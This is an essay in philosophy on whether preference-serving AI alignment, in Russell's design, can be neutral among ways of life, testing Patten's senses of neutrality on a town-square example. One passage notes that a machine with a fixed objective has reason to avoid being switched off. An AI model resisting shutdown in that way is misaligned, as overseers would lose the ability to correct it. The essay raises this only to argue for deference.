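# Can an AI alignment target be neutral among conceptions of the good?

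## The claim that serving people's preferences takes no side

AI alignment is research that tries to make artificial intelligence systems act in accordance with what people intend or value. People disagree about what is valuable and show little sign of stopping, so the designers of such a system have to decide what to align it with. Some of them think they can do this without choosing among ways of life, by building a system that finds out what people want and helps them get it, whatever it is. On this view, the system would not favour a monk's way of life over a merchant's.

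A *conception of the good* is a person's or group's view of what makes a life worth living. It can be religious, like a family's belief that one day in seven belongs to God, or secular, like a shopkeeper's belief that a life has gone well if it was spent working hard, owing nothing and building up a business for the children. Conceptions of the good come with *first-order values*, which are judgments about what is good or worth doing, such as "prayer matters more than trade". Some opinions about morality are not first-order. "Moral judgments only express feelings" is a claim about the status of such judgments, and "when we disagree, we vote" is a procedure for settling conflicts among them. A person could accept both and still have no view on whether prayer matters more than trade.

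### What a system can serve

An *alignment target* is whatever designers build an AI system to serve or comply with, such as a user's orders or a written list of principles. Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, argues that the phrase "human values" is too broad to specify a target, because values vary from person to person, conflict with one another and change. Designers have to pick something more definite. Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, sets out six options, and the choice among them affects what an assistant should do when a smoker tells it to order cigarettes.

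| Target | What the system does | What happens with the cigarettes |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions | What the person tells it to do | It orders cigarettes, possibly a thousand cartons, since nobody gave a number |
| Expressed intentions | What the person means it to do | It orders one pack of the usual brand |
| Revealed preferences | What the person's behaviour shows they prefer | It keeps the cupboard stocked, because the smoker buys a pack every day |
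| Informed preferences | What the person would want if rational and informed | It may order nothing, if a clear view of the risks would make this smoker want to quit |
| Interests | What is objectively best for the person | It orders nothing and offers help with quitting |
| Values | What it morally ought to do, by the standards of the individual or society | It depends on the standards; some would forbid smoking near the children |

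A *preference-serving design* aims to give people what they want, or what they would want under idealised conditions. A music service that queues up whatever a listener tends to play serves actual preferences. An assistant that holds back a purchase at two in the morning, because its owner would regret it on reflection, serves idealised ones. Li (2026), in *Beyond Preference-based Value-alignment*, says such designs usually come with the assumption that preferences are values in concrete form, so that a machine that behaves as people prefer also behaves in line with their values.

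In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) reject the wider outlook, which they call "preferentist". They break it into four theses. The first is that people act, roughly, to satisfy their preferences as far as they can. The second is that a rational agent, human or artificial, maximises expected utility, which is the probability-weighted average of how strongly it prefers each possible outcome. The third is that a system aligned with one person satisfies that person's preferences as fully as possible. The fourth is that a system aligned with many people does the same for their aggregate preferences.

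Alignment researchers very often treat people's preferences as a stand-in for their values. In *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) reviewed 94 papers on value alignment and found that 82 per cent did this, 87 per cent used utility maximisation in some form, and 79 per cent never said what they meant by values. The sample probably leans towards preferences, because the researchers drew it from papers citing four well-known works, three of which have human preferences or human feedback in their titles, but the pattern is still clear. Researchers who take this approach sometimes also claim to be impartial. Leike and others (2018), whom Smart and colleagues quote, describe their method as agnostic about the ethical paradigm, given enough feedback.

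### Russell's three principles

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, made a preference-serving design the centre of his 2019 book *Human Compatible*. His complaint is about what he calls the standard model of AI, in which people give a machine a fixed objective and the machine pursues it. In an interview on the Future of Life Institute's *AI Alignment Podcast* (2019), he pointed out that someone who sends another person for coffee does not mean coffee at all costs. The errand does not license killing anyone, or emptying a bank account. Likewise a passenger who tells a self-driving car to go to the airport may no longer want to go there after a call from the hospital about an injured child. A machine whose sole objective is the coffee or the airport has no place for any of this. Russell proposes three principles instead:

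1. The machine has a single objective, which is to realise human preferences as fully as it can.
2. It starts out uncertain what those preferences are.
3. Its evidence about them comes, in the end, from what people do.

In *If We Succeed*, Russell (2022) uses "preferences" to mean preferences among lotteries over complete futures, which are gambles whose outcomes are whole ways the world might go from now on. A taste for coffee is a small part of such a preference, and a believer's wish to live in a town that keeps a day of rest is another part. A person's conception of the good therefore enters the machine's calculations in the same form as their taste in drinks, though it may carry far more weight.

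The machine's uncertainty is a spread of probabilities over hypotheses about what someone wants, and it revises these as evidence comes in. To do that it needs some assumption about how wants lead to choices. The usual one, as Zhi-Xuan and colleagues explain, is that people choose better options more often but not always:

$$P(c) \propto \exp\left(\beta\, E[U(c)]\right)$$

Here $P(c)$ is the probability that the person makes choice $c$, $E[U(c)]$ is the expected utility of that choice to them, and $\beta$ measures how reliably they choose what they prefer. At $\beta = 0$ they choose at random, and as $\beta$ grows they come closer to always choosing what they prefer. Suppose a machine assigns equal probability to Ann valuing coffee one unit above tea and to her valuing tea one unit above coffee. With $\beta = 1$, a coffee-lover picks coffee about 73 per cent of the time and a tea-lover about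 27 per cent. If Ann picks coffee, the probability that she is a coffee-lover rises from 50 to 73 per cent. If she picks coffee again the next day, it rises to 88 per cent.

Russell counts much more than picking drinks as behaviour, including commands, requests, permissions, inaction, and the artifacts and social structures that people have built. In the Future of Life Institute interview he adds books, films and broadcasts, and remarks that a person who leaves a question unanswered may be showing annoyance at it. He also gives the person an active role. He models the situation as an "assistance game", in which a human who knows the goal and a machine that does not are both working towards it, so the human has a reason to teach and the machine has a reason to interpret the human's actions as teaching.

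Russell is mainly interested in safety. A machine with a fixed objective has no reason to ask permission and some reason to avoid being switched off, since it cannot achieve its objective once it is off. A machine that is uncertain about what its owner wants can have a reason to defer. Suppose a plan has a 70 per cent chance of being worth 10 to the owner and a 30 per cent chance of being worth −20. If the machine goes ahead without asking, the average result is 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 20, or 1. If it lets the owner stop the plan in the bad case, the average is 0.7 × 10, or 7. Deferring therefore satisfies the owner's preferences better, provided the owner can recognise the bad case.

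### Three claims to impartiality

Russell says the most common misunderstanding of his book is that he wants to install an ideal value system of his own design. Critics ask whose values will go into the machine, and what entitles a well-off Western scientist to choose them. In an essay, Nathan Gardels, the editor of *Noema Magazine*, raised the related worry that no one conception of the good life suits all times and peoples. Russell wrote back, and Gardels printed the reply in *Human-Compatible AI*, together with a passage from the book. The reply and the passage contain three claims relevant to neutrality.

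Russell denies that he is putting values into the machine. It would learn to predict which life each person would prefer, and in principle it could hold billions of models, one for everybody on Earth. He notes that Facebook already kept more than two billion individual profiles. The designer supplies a way of learning preferences, while their content comes from the people the machine serves. Russell takes this approach partly out of caution, because it is hard to get values exactly right and getting them wrong could be catastrophic.

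Russell also recommends the word "preferences" over "values" because it seems to avoid prior judgments about morality. In ordinary speech, values are what people use to resolve moral dilemmas, but economists and AI researchers use "value" to mean roughly the same as utility, the desirability of anything "from pizza to paradise". Russell wants the economists' sense. For example, one can record that a household prefers a quiet day of rest without saying that it is right to do so.

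Russell's boldest claim was a reply to Gardels, who had concluded that alignment must recognise plural belief systems and incommensurate cultures. Russell answered that a simple utilitarian AI, one that maximises the sum of everybody's utilities, would necessarily implement that plurality. An action that affected only Chinese people would reflect what Russell called their "supposed" communitarian values, and one that affected only Americans their "supposed" individualism. The reasoning is easy to reconstruct. The machine picks the action $a$ with the largest total $\sum_i U_i(a)$, where $U_i(a)$ is the utility of the action to person $i$. If the choice between two actions makes no difference to Americans, their terms are the same in both totals and cancel out, so the choice depends only on Chinese preferences.

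This is correct as arithmetic if the Americans really are unaffected, which also means having no preferences about how people in China live. If an action affects both groups and they want different things, both groups' preferences have to be counted. Russell accepts this, and says trade-offs would be just as necessary if the United Nations or God were choosing. He also limits how much a religious preference can count, since a right to life outweighs anyone's wish to kill for their faith.

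Russell makes three claims here, about who supplies the values, how designers should describe them, and what the machine would do with them. Each could be true even if the others were false. He does not describe the machine as neutral in these passages.

### Why the idea appeals to a moral error theorist

*Moral error theory* is the view that people who make moral judgments mean to state objective truths, and that there are no such truths. The philosopher J. L. Mackie gave it its best-known defence. On this view, someone who says "cruelty is wrong" means to report a fact that holds whatever anyone feels about cruelty, and no such fact exists. They are mistaken in the same way as someone who calls a comet an omen when there are no omens. Error theorists can detest cruelty as much as anyone, but they deny that their detestation reflects a moral fact.

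Someone who believes this and has to choose an alignment target can no longer use several of the usual reasons. They cannot propose that the machine promote piety or autonomy because it is truly good. On this view neither is, and a designer who writes either into the machine has written in a mistake or a personal taste. But it is still an ordinary fact that the believing family want the day kept quiet and that the shopkeeper wants to trade, and a machine can learn such facts by watching and asking. So what people want looks like the only thing left to serve, and serving it looks like the only policy that does not involve claiming moral knowledge.

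*Robustness to fundamental uncertainty in AGI alignment (2018)* applies this reasoning to AI design. If there are no moral facts, an advanced AI has to learn human values, and settle conflicts among them, without any assumption that depends on such facts. It might find norms for settling those conflicts in people's preferences, since two people who want incompatible things may both also want a fair settlement. The paper adds that this approach might work even if error theory is false. If moral facts do exist, they have presumably influenced what people value, so an AI that studied only people's values might still end up roughly where the facts would have led it.

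Russell's case does not depend on any of this. He fears that designers will get values wrong, and one can share that fear while believing there are values to get right. Error theorists have to express the fear differently. In *The Challenge of Value Alignment*, Gabriel and Ghazavi (2021) want design methods that guard against moral error, and they admit in a footnote that an error theorist would dispute the idea.

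"The one thing left" is also an overstatement, because people's moral beliefs are facts about them just as their wants are, and error theory leaves both in place. Gabriel argues that a machine could only ever follow beliefs about value, and that there are reasons to have it follow a community's shared beliefs whether or not anything makes them true, because such beliefs help people cooperate and keep relations between them stable. He ends up favouring principles over preferences as the target, and an error theorist could consistently agree. Error theory removes a certain kind of argument for a target, and it may remove that kind of argument for preferences too, which would make it harder to derive neutrality from the theory.

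### A town square on the day of rest

Suppose the 100 households in a town share one AI, which decides how the town uses its main square on the weekly day of rest. The square can stay quiet for worship, open as a market, or host a festival, but only one at a time. Some households believe the day belongs to God, some live by trade and are proud of it, and others think music and company are the point of the rest of the week. As Russell suggests, the AI models each household's preferences, adds up the households' utilities for each use of the square, and picks the use with the highest total.

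Everyone in the town has to live with whatever happens in the square. This makes the square a good case for asking about neutrality, and it is also why Russell's example of the Chinese and the Americans is not much help here. People tend to confuse two other questions with the question of neutrality.

One is whether the AI can learn the households' preferences accurately. A family that never comes to the market may object to trading on a holy day, be short of money, or dislike crowds. Russell points out that a machine that assumed perfect rationality might conclude that a chess player who blundered and lost had wanted to lose. The formula for choice given above has a deeper problem. Its predictions stay the same if we reverse the signs of $\beta$ and of every utility, so observed choices fit a person who systematically avoids what they want as well as they fit one who pursues it. Zhi-Xuan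 and colleagues report that a preference for simpler explanations does not remove this ambiguity. People are also inconsistent. Li cites two experiments in which about half the participants made choices that did not fit standard models of rational preference. These are serious obstacles to building such a machine, but Großmann rightly separates finding out what people want from deciding what the target should be, and a perfect solution to the first problem would leave the second unsolved.

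The other question is whose preferences count. Traders from the next valley would like a market, the town's children may want something their parents do not, and people who have not been born yet will inherit whatever customs develop. Alignment research often leaves this question open. Smart and colleagues found that 91 per cent of the papers they reviewed named no particular group whose values the system should follow. Ouyang and colleagues, whom they quote, were franker than most in saying that their own model followed the preferences of a specific group, mostly the people they had hired to label data and the researchers themselves. Such a model could be biased simply because its designers consulted too few people, and consulting more would be a remedy.

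Suppose both matters are settled, so that the AI knows exactly what every household wants, those wants don't change, and the 100 households count equally and nobody else counts. The AI then chooses one use for the square, and two groups of households do not get the day they hoped for. Whether it has taken a side depends on whether we judge it by what it aims to bring about, the reasons its designers can give for it, how far it accommodates each household, or how worship, trade and festivity fare in the town in later years. Someone who considers only the later years may settle the question quickly. Gabriel and Ghazavi hold that, whatever the truth about the nature of value, no large-scale technology is "value neutral" in the sense of leaving the balance of possible outcomes unchanged. An AI that changes this balance could still be neutral in its aim or in the reasons behind it.

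## Neutrality of aim, justification, treatment and effect

Political philosophers have debated since the 1970s whether a state can avoid favouring one of its citizens' ways of life over the others. "Neutral" has several meanings in this debate, and a policy can be neutral in one sense but not in another.

Patten's *Liberal Neutrality* sorts these meanings by dividing a political decision into three parts. A state adopts a policy *P* with intentions *I*, and the policy will probably have effects *E*. Suppose a council closes its offices on Sundays, intending to give its staff a day off together. The closure is the policy. One effect is that Christian employees can go to church, while Jewish employees who observe the Sabbath on Saturday have to use their holiday allowance to take that day off.

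Intentions include both aims and justifications. An aim is the state of affairs the council wants to bring about, such as a shared day off. A justification is its fundamental reason for the policy, such as a belief that rested staff work better. Patten notes that Arneson (1990) had drawn much the same distinction in *Neutrality and Utility*, using the word "procedure" for what Patten calls justification. This gives four senses of neutrality:

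- *Neutrality of aim* concerns *I*. A state violates it by adopting a policy in order to make some conception of the good more or less successful.
- *Neutrality of justification* also concerns *I*. A state violates it when its fundamental reason for a policy involves a judgment about the value of a particular conception of the good.
- *Neutrality of treatment* concerns *P*. A state violates it when its policies accommodate some conceptions of the good more than others. A policy accommodates a conception if it is likely to help that conception succeed, given whatever else success requires.
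- *Neutrality of effect* concerns *E*. A state violates it when a policy makes some conception of the good more or less successful, relative to an appropriate baseline, and the state does nothing to change the success of rival conceptions to the same degree.

A policy can be neutral in its aim without being neutral in its justification. A government might give every religion the same grant because its ministers believe the one true faith commands generosity towards rivals. The ministers' aim is neutral among religions, since they are not trying to win members for that faith, but their justification depends on a judgment about its worth.

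Patten measures the success of a conception of the good by how many people hold it (its popularity) and how easily they can live by it (its realizability). If a town moves its only bus route away from the mosque, Islam becomes less realizable there even if nobody leaves the faith.

Lowry (2011), in *Perfectionism for Neutralists*, defines these terms slightly differently from Patten. Lowry's neutrality of effect forbids any state action that makes a conception of the good more likely to flourish or die out, so a policy that helped every conception equally would violate Lowry's version but satisfy Patten's. Lowry's neutrality of justification forbids reliance on claims about the good that some reasonable members of society reject. If everyone agreed that the pious life was best, a state could act on that belief and still be neutral in Lowry's sense, but not in Patten's. The Stanford Encyclopedia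 of Philosophy objects to rules that let a state promote whatever its society agrees on, since a state that promotes a religion does not look neutral merely because the religion has wide support.

### Rawls's and Raz's terms

John Rawls is the best-known defender of *political liberalism*, the view that basic political principles should be acceptable to reasonable citizens with different conceptions of the good. In *Political Liberalism* (1993) he discusses a further sense of neutrality, *procedural neutrality*. A procedure is neutral in this sense if people can justify it without appealing to any moral values, or by appealing only to thin ones such as impartiality and consistency.

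In Patten's scheme, procedural neutrality belongs with *I*, as a stricter relative of neutrality of justification. A state that bans slavery because it wrongs free and equal persons has appealed to a substantial moral value, so it is not procedurally neutral. It can still be neutral in justification, because it has not ranked anyone's way of life. Klosko reports in *Rawls's Public Reason and American Society* that Rawls held his own theory to be neutral in aim but not in procedure or effect. The theory assumes much more than impartiality, since it starts from a view of society as a fair system of cooperation and of people as free and equal.

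Joseph Raz, a critic of neutrality, set out a different vocabulary in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986). *The Impossibility of Political Neutrality* (Iwasa, 2010) reviews it. Someone who can affect how two parties fare shows "principled neutrality" if they help or hinder both equally, and do so because the effect is equal. "By-product neutrality" requires only the equal effect, whatever the reason. An editor who gives two election candidates the same space, so as not to influence the race, is neutral on principle. Printers who strike for higher pay and deprive both candidates of coverage may be neutral as a by-product.

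By-product neutrality is therefore a condition on *E* alone, while principled neutrality adds a condition on *I*. The added condition is stronger than Patten's neutrality of aim, because Raz's agent must try to affect everyone equally, whereas Patten's state must only avoid trying to favour anyone.

Raz also distinguishes two possible scopes for neutrality. The narrower covers only people's chances of living by the conceptions of the good they already hold, which is roughly Patten's realizability. The wider also covers how likely they are to adopt one conception rather than another, and so includes popularity. Raz assumes that neutralists want the wider scope, since they seldom say otherwise.

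"Narrow neutrality" and "comprehensive neutrality" differ in which kinds of help count. Narrow neutrality covers only what the parties would not want if they were not fighting, while comprehensive neutrality covers everything relevant to the conflict. A country that keeps selling food, but no weapons, to one side in a war satisfies the first and violates the second. This distinction is separate from those in Patten's scheme, because it can be applied to policies as well as to their effects.

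In all these versions, equal effect means equal help or hindrance, which need not produce equal results. Raz borrows an example from Alan Montefiore in which two children quarrel and each asks their father for support. If he stays out of the quarrel or helps both equally, the older and stronger child wins. Raz thinks the father can be neutral and still be unfair to the younger child.

### A church, a tax and a playing field

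In one of Patten's three test cases for these senses of neutrality, a state makes the majority's religion its official church, although the legislators have no idea whether the religion is true. In Patten's article, the legislators expect this to strengthen the state's authority. In his later book, as Lister (2015) explains in *Neutrality as a Basis for Minority Cultural Rights*, they want to keep the peace. People of any faith can share the aim of avoiding bloodshed, so the policy is neutral in justification. It is not neutral in treatment, because only one religion gets official status, and presumably not neutral in effect, if that status attracts members.

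It is less clear whether supporting a church for the sake of civil peace is neutral in aim. Patten says it is, because the legislators want the social consequences. But if the church can keep the peace only by flourishing, the legislators are trying to make it flourish, as a means. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a stricter rule that some neutralists could adopt in response. It forbids a state to aim at promoting some permissible conceptions of the good over others, even as a means to neutral ends. Supporting the church for civil peace would break this rule.

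In the next case a state taxes the goods used in one way of life at 15 per cent and the goods used in a rival way of life at 25 per cent. If a worshipper's candles and a fiddler's strings each cost 100 before tax, the worshipper pays 115 and the fiddler 125. The state need not think worship better than music, or want more of it. A plausible motive, as in Patten's related example of a special tax on lacrosse, is that enthusiasts keep paying. The aim and the justification are then both to raise money, and so neutral, but the treatment is unequal. If no fiddler gives up playing, the tax has no effect on popularity. But it makes the fiddler's life a little harder to afford, so it is not neutral in effect if one counts realizability.

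The remaining case is a public field where the local authority used to forbid team sports but now lets any group sign up to play one. Many people in the area want to play softball, but too few want to play cricket to ever make up a proper game. Everyone has the same right to use the field, so the policy is neutral in treatment, and neither its aim nor its justification favours either sport. But its effects are very unequal, because softball has become much easier to play and cricket hardly any easier.

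| Sense | Church established for civil peace | Taxes of 15% and 25%, to raise revenue | Field open to every team sport |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aim | Neutral, unless promoting the church as a means counts | Neutral | Neutral |
| Justification | Neutral | Neutral | Neutral |
| Treatment | Not neutral | Not neutral | Neutral |
| Effect | Not neutral | Neutral in popularity if nobody changes their way of life, but not in realizability | Not neutral |

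The verdicts differ because the same aim can lead to different policies, and the same policy can have different effects. Legislators who want peace could establish a church or separate church and state. The rule for the field would have helped cricket more than softball in a town full of cricketers. Which verdict matters most depends on why someone wanted neutrality. *Neutrality, Political* makes this point about the choice between neutral reasons and equal impact. A believer who resents officials judging their faith will care about justification, while one who fears that the faith is dying out will care more about effects.

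### Patten's dilemma and his way out of it

Before Patten, most philosophers understood neutrality in terms of either intentions or effects. He argues that both approaches fail. If neutrality depends on intentions, too much counts as neutral, including an official church, which clearly takes sides.

Almost nothing is neutral if neutrality is judged by effects. Freedom of religion and association makes it harder for dull and unpopular ways of life to keep their members than if the law forbade people to leave. A fair distribution of income makes it harder for people with expensive tastes to live well. Liberals do not think they owe anyone compensation for these effects, so Patten concludes that they do not really believe in neutrality of effect. Many liberals also doubt that it is feasible, as Freeman (2020) does in *Democracy, Religion & Public Reason*.

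Neutrality of treatment is meant to give the right answer in both kinds of case. The official church fails because the state gives it something it denies to other religions. The basic liberties pass because the same rules apply to the dull and the exciting. Patten thinks a state has a strong reason to be neutral in this way, though other reasons can sometimes outweigh it. He bases this on a value that he admits is not neutral, a fair opportunity for people to live by their own conceptions of the good.

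According to Patten, a state can accommodate people equally in three ways. In one, which he calls *privatization*, the state makes general rules and otherwise neither helps nor hinders the activities that make up particular ways of life. Examples are separating church and state and leaving the supply of candles and fiddle strings to the market.

In *generic entanglement*, the state provides things that people need whatever their conception of the good. A city that sends fire engines to a burning synagogue in a sense helps Judaism, but it would also send them to a mosque or a bowling alley. Patten thinks schools and health care are somewhat less pure examples, because only a core of what they offer is useful to nearly everyone.

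*Evenhandedness* means helping different groups with different things. For example, a council that builds a skateboard park also tries to provide swimming pools and squash courts. Patten links this approach to the rights of minority cultures. Lister gives the example of a state that has to do its business in a few languages, which favours the people who speak them, and that may owe speakers of other languages some accommodation elsewhere. On this approach, one has to look at a state's policies together, since a policy that favours one group may be balanced by others.

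Patten considers privatization the purest of these strategies, but says a liberal state will sometimes have good reason to choose another. He leaves open how it should decide, and allows that intentions or effects might become relevant again in that decision.

Lister is not convinced by the dilemma, because the example of the official church shows at most that neutral reasons are not enough, and one could require equal treatment as well. This seems right, since the ministers who fund all religions equally on the authority of the true one treat those religions alike, but members of the other religions could still object to their reason. The stricter rule about means and ends rules out the official church but not the unequal tax, because the tax does not work by promoting any way of life. Neutrality of treatment therefore adds something that the tests of intention miss, but does not replace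 them.

Lister also thinks Patten makes neutrality of effect look sillier than it is. He argues that nobody has ever believed a state must guarantee equal outcomes whatever people choose. In his view, a policy's effects depend on which alternative it is compared with, and the basic liberties look biased only because Patten compares them with locking people into their ways of life.

### How to measure accommodation

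Patten raises a problem with his own proposal, neutrality of treatment. A policy accommodates a conception of the good if it tends to help that conception succeed. If we can only tell whether two policies are equally accommodating by checking whether they help equally, then neutrality of treatment is the same as neutrality of effect.

Patten replies by imagining a philanthropist dividing 100,000 between an orchestra and a hospice. The orchestra would need 70,000 to do as well as the hospice would with 30,000. The philanthropist can aim for equal success by giving the orchestra 70,000 and the hospice 30,000, or can give each 50,000. Money is useful only because of what it tends to achieve, but anyone can count it without knowing what it will achieve. So it is possible to equalise inputs without equalising outcomes. Patten thinks this holds in a wide range of cases, such as tax rates and permission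 to use a field.

The reply shows that the two neutralities can differ, but it is less helpful about what to count. Lister changes the example so that the philanthropist gives to two school associations, one in a rich neighbourhood and one in a poor one. Equal grants might not be equal treatment here, because the rich school can easily raise money by itself. We seem to need a theory of justice to say what equal treatment would be. Dress codes raise the same difficulty. Freeman notes that a ban on religious headgear at school or work seems unfair to minority religions for which such headgear is very important. The ban gives everyone the same rule, but it leaves some people free to follow fewer of their religious practices than others.

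Another idea, which Lister considers and rejects, is to treat each conception of the good as having an ideal set of policies and to look for a compromise equally far from all of them. Iwasa uses a toy example to show that this can fail with only three people. If one person wants −4 units of something and another wants 6, the state can provide 1, which is 5 away from both. But if a third person wants exactly 1, no amount is equally far from all three. The state could provide 1,000, which is almost equally far from everyone in relative terms, but nobody wants that. Lister objects that policies should not be equally distant from every conception of the good, since some are hostile to freedom of religion or to the equality of women.

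Lister suspects that neutrality of treatment is just neutrality about direct effects, measured from the right baseline with the right background conditions held fixed. Patten's later definition does mention a baseline, which is odd for a view that isn't supposed to be about effects. Even if Lister is right, a test of direct effects and a test of all effects give different results for the softball field, so separate names for them are still useful. A claim of equal treatment is therefore incomplete until someone says what is being held equal.

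### From states to AI systems

An AI system also has something like intentions, a policy and effects, but the intentions are divided between its designers and the machine. The designers have reasons for choosing an alignment target, and the machine has an objective, which is whatever it works to bring about. Neutrality of justification is therefore a test of the designers' reasons, and neutrality of aim is mainly a test of the machine's objective.

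The designers' reasons and the machine's aim can differ more sharply than a government's reasons and aims do. Suppose a ministry that cares only about civil peace orders a tutoring system whose sole objective is to spread the majority religion. The ministry's reason is neutral, as it was with the official church. But the machine's objective doesn't include peace, so we can no longer say that it promotes the religion only as a means to peace, and its aim is not neutral. Designers can also have partisan aims that don't appear in the machine's objective. For example, a company might build an assistant that serves whatever its users want because the owners hope this will weaken traditional religion.

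Some neutralists prefer to judge governments by their public justifications because, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, officials may have several motives at once and their aims are not always visible. AI systems present a similar difficulty. Designers can publish their reasons and specify an objective, but training may produce a system that pursues something slightly different.

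AI researchers use "policy" to mean the rule that determines what a system does given what it observes, which is very close to Patten's *P*. An assistant's policy covers what it recommends, what it refuses to do and how much effort it makes. An assistant that helps write a sermon for one religion and refuses an equivalent request from another violates neutrality of treatment, whatever its designers intended. If it helps both with equal care, it satisfies neutrality of treatment, as the field does, even when one religion has ten times as many preachers asking for help.

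Patten's strategies have counterparts here too. Much as in privatization, an assistant could decline to tell any user which religion is best. It could help with spelling and arithmetic, which are useful in nearly any way of life. Or it could be evenhanded and plan kosher dinners for one user, Lent for another and a marathon diet for a third. The effects *E* are what happens to these ways of life once many people rely on the system, including whether they gain or lose members and become easier or harder to follow.

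Russell's claims to impartiality concern different kinds of neutrality. When he denies putting values into the machine, he is talking about its objective and his reasons for choosing it. His claim that a machine that added up everyone's utilities would implement a plurality of cultures is about what the machine would do.

### The four senses in the town square

Suppose 50 of the town's 100 households want a market in the square on the day of rest, 30 want quiet for worship and 20 want a festival. Each gains 10 units of utility from its favourite use and nothing from the others. The market yields 500 units in total, worship 300 and the festival 200, so the AI opens the market every week.

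Whether adding up preferences is neutral in justification depends on why the designers chose it. If they feared getting people's values wrong, as Russell does, they have made no judgment about worship or trade. But the choice isn't neutral if they made it because they expected the market to win and thought a commercial town was better.

The AI's objective is the highest total, whatever produces it. If the households' preferences for worship and trade were swapped, the square would go quiet. Voting theorists call this kind of symmetry "neutrality", and the name *formal neutrality* distinguishes it from Patten's senses. The AI tries to bring about a market, but only as a means to the highest total, so it is neutral in aim if means do not count. The official church raised the same doubt about whether they do.

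Whether the AI is neutral in treatment depends on what we count. It gives each household's preferences the same weight in the sum. But neutrality of treatment is about accommodating conceptions of the good, and here they need time in the square. The traders get the square every week and the others never get it. This can't be defended in the same way as the example of the field, where the cricketers could have played if they had found enough players, because the 30 worshipping households have enough people for a service and still cannot have the square.

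An evenhanded AI might give each group a turn. Over three weeks this would produce a total of 1,000 (500 + 300 + 200), while three markets would produce 1,500. An AI that maximises the total will therefore choose a market every week, unless the households value turn-taking itself or get tired of markets.

The effects are also unequal. Compared with leaving the square empty, the market makes trading easier and quiet worship harder, and does nothing for those who wanted a festival. Any change in popularity would take longer to appear, perhaps when the children of worshipping families start to rent stalls.

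## Whether neutrality of effect can be defined or achieved

Many political philosophers would say that the market in the town square was bound to have unequal effects. Some object that neutrality of effect has no definite meaning, because whether a policy helps or hinders a way of life depends on what one compares it with. Others say that it has a meaning, but that no state or machine could achieve it. The two objections are difficult to combine, because if "equal effect" has no definite meaning, it is hard to see how anyone could know that it is unachievable.

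### What someone has to specify

Suppose the town's AI also draws up work rotas, and usually gives people the day of rest off when they ask for it. Of the town's 100 households, 45 now keep the day, 30 for worship and 15 for leisure. With the AI, 41 will keep it in ten years. If the town had never had the AI, only 35 would, because employers would have pushed more people into weekend shifts.

| How households spend the day | Now | In ten years, with the AI | In ten years, without it | Change from now | Difference the AI makes |
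|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rest, with worship | 30 | 22 | 24 | −8 | −2 |
| Rest, without worship | 15 | 19 | 11 | +4 | +8 |
| Trade | 35 | 37 | 43 | +2 | −6 |
| Festivity | 20 | 22 | 22 | +2 | 0 |

If the baseline is the town as it is today, the AI hinders the day of rest, because four fewer households keep it. If the baseline is the town as it would be without the AI, the AI helps, because six more households keep it. The effect on trade also reverses, from a gain of two to a loss of six.

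Iwasa attributes to Raz the argument that there are always several baselines, which lead to conflicting judgments, and "no rational grounds to prefer one to the others". This is too strong. A doctor who wants to know whether a drug works compares patients who took it with similar patients who did not. Comparing patients only with their earlier condition would not account for those who would have recovered or got worse anyway. For the same reason, someone who wants to know how the AI affected the day of rest should prefer the baseline without the AI. Measured against that baseline, the AI reduced the number of households giving up the day from ten to four.

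However, "without the AI" could mean several things. The council might have voted on the square each year, or bought a simpler program that only took bookings. A town choosing between two programs should compare them with each other. To know whether it owes the worshippers anything, the town may need to imagine one that treats them fairly, perhaps where employers cannot force anybody to work on the holy day. If 44 households would keep the day there, that is three more than keep it with the AI. The town cannot find this last baseline by prediction alone, because it depends on a view about what people owe one another.

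Raz gives an example in which even doing nothing is hard to classify as neutral or not. Uruguay has no dealings with either side in a war between Somalia and Ethiopia, but it could sell both of them something useful that only one of them is short of. If failing to sell it counts as hindering that side, Uruguay has to start selling to stay neutral. But on the ordinary understanding of neutrality, starting to sell it during the war would be a breach.

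The legal scholar Wojciech Sadurski replied that each side goes to war with rational expectations about who will supply it. Neither side expected supplies from Uruguay, so Uruguay doesn't hinder either by withholding them. Iwasa objects that rational people can expect different things in the same circumstances if they start from different assumptions. Sadurski's test also seems to work better for old arrangements than for new ones. When the town first installs its AI, nobody has settled expectations about it. Ten years later the traders have bought vans because they rely on a weekly market, so closing it would look like hindering them, even though opening it had looked like helping them.

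We also have to specify a measure of success. Patten offers two, popularity and realizability (or ease), and they behave differently. Each of the last two columns of the table adds up to zero, because a household that leaves one group joins another. So if the AI changed all $n$ groups by the same amount $\Delta$, then $n\Delta = 0$, and $\Delta$ must be zero. Equal percentage changes give the same result. As long as the number of households is fixed and each lives in one way, an AI has an equal effect on popularity only if it leaves every group the same size as in the baseline. Households can still switch groups, provided the switches cancel out.

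Neutrality is easier to achieve when measured by how easy each way of life is to follow than by how popular it is, since a good rota could make life easier for the worshippers and the traders at once. The two measures can also move in opposite directions. The AI might make the day of rest easier to keep while a livelier market tempted the worshippers' children away from it. Sadurski thinks liberals need to care only about people's chances of living by the conceptions they already have. He considers it impossible and unnecessary to ensure equal influence on which conceptions people adopt. Rawls also saw no reason to measure success by the number of adherents, since a small group can find its way of life fully worthy of its allegiance.

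But it is not obvious how to measure ease. Rawls points out that some people's religious duties include pilgrimages or building magnificent cathedrals, while other people's cost much less. Suppose a pilgrimage costs 2,000 and prayer at home costs nothing. If the state gives both believers the same sum, prayer at home remains easier. To make the two equally affordable, it has to pay the pilgrim 2,000 and the other believer nothing. Rawls thought such a policy would lead to deep religious conflict. Some practices are also supposed to be hard, so making a fast easier would not obviously help people who believe in fasting.

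The measured effect also depends on the time span. Suppose that after one year, while the market was still a novelty, 38 households kept the day of rest with the AI and 44 would have kept it without. Compared with the same alternative, the AI would then have led to six fewer households keeping the day after one year and six more after ten. A short span misses what happens when children grow up, but over a long one so much else changes that it is hard to tell which effects are the AI's.

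Finally, someone has to decide what counts as one conception of the good. The number of households keeping the day of rest rose by six because eight more rested without worship and two fewer worshipped. If keeping the day is a single conception, the AI helped it. A minister who thinks that rest without worship has little to do with God would say the AI did harm. Some conceptions may not count at all. Patten gives the state no reason to be neutral towards those that are hostile to other people's self-determination, meaning their pursuit of their own conceptions of the good. It can also be unclear whether a conception remains the same one over time. If every congregation wrote its sermons with the same assistant and the sermons came to sound like advertisements for the festival, the number of worshippers might stay the same while their beliefs changed.

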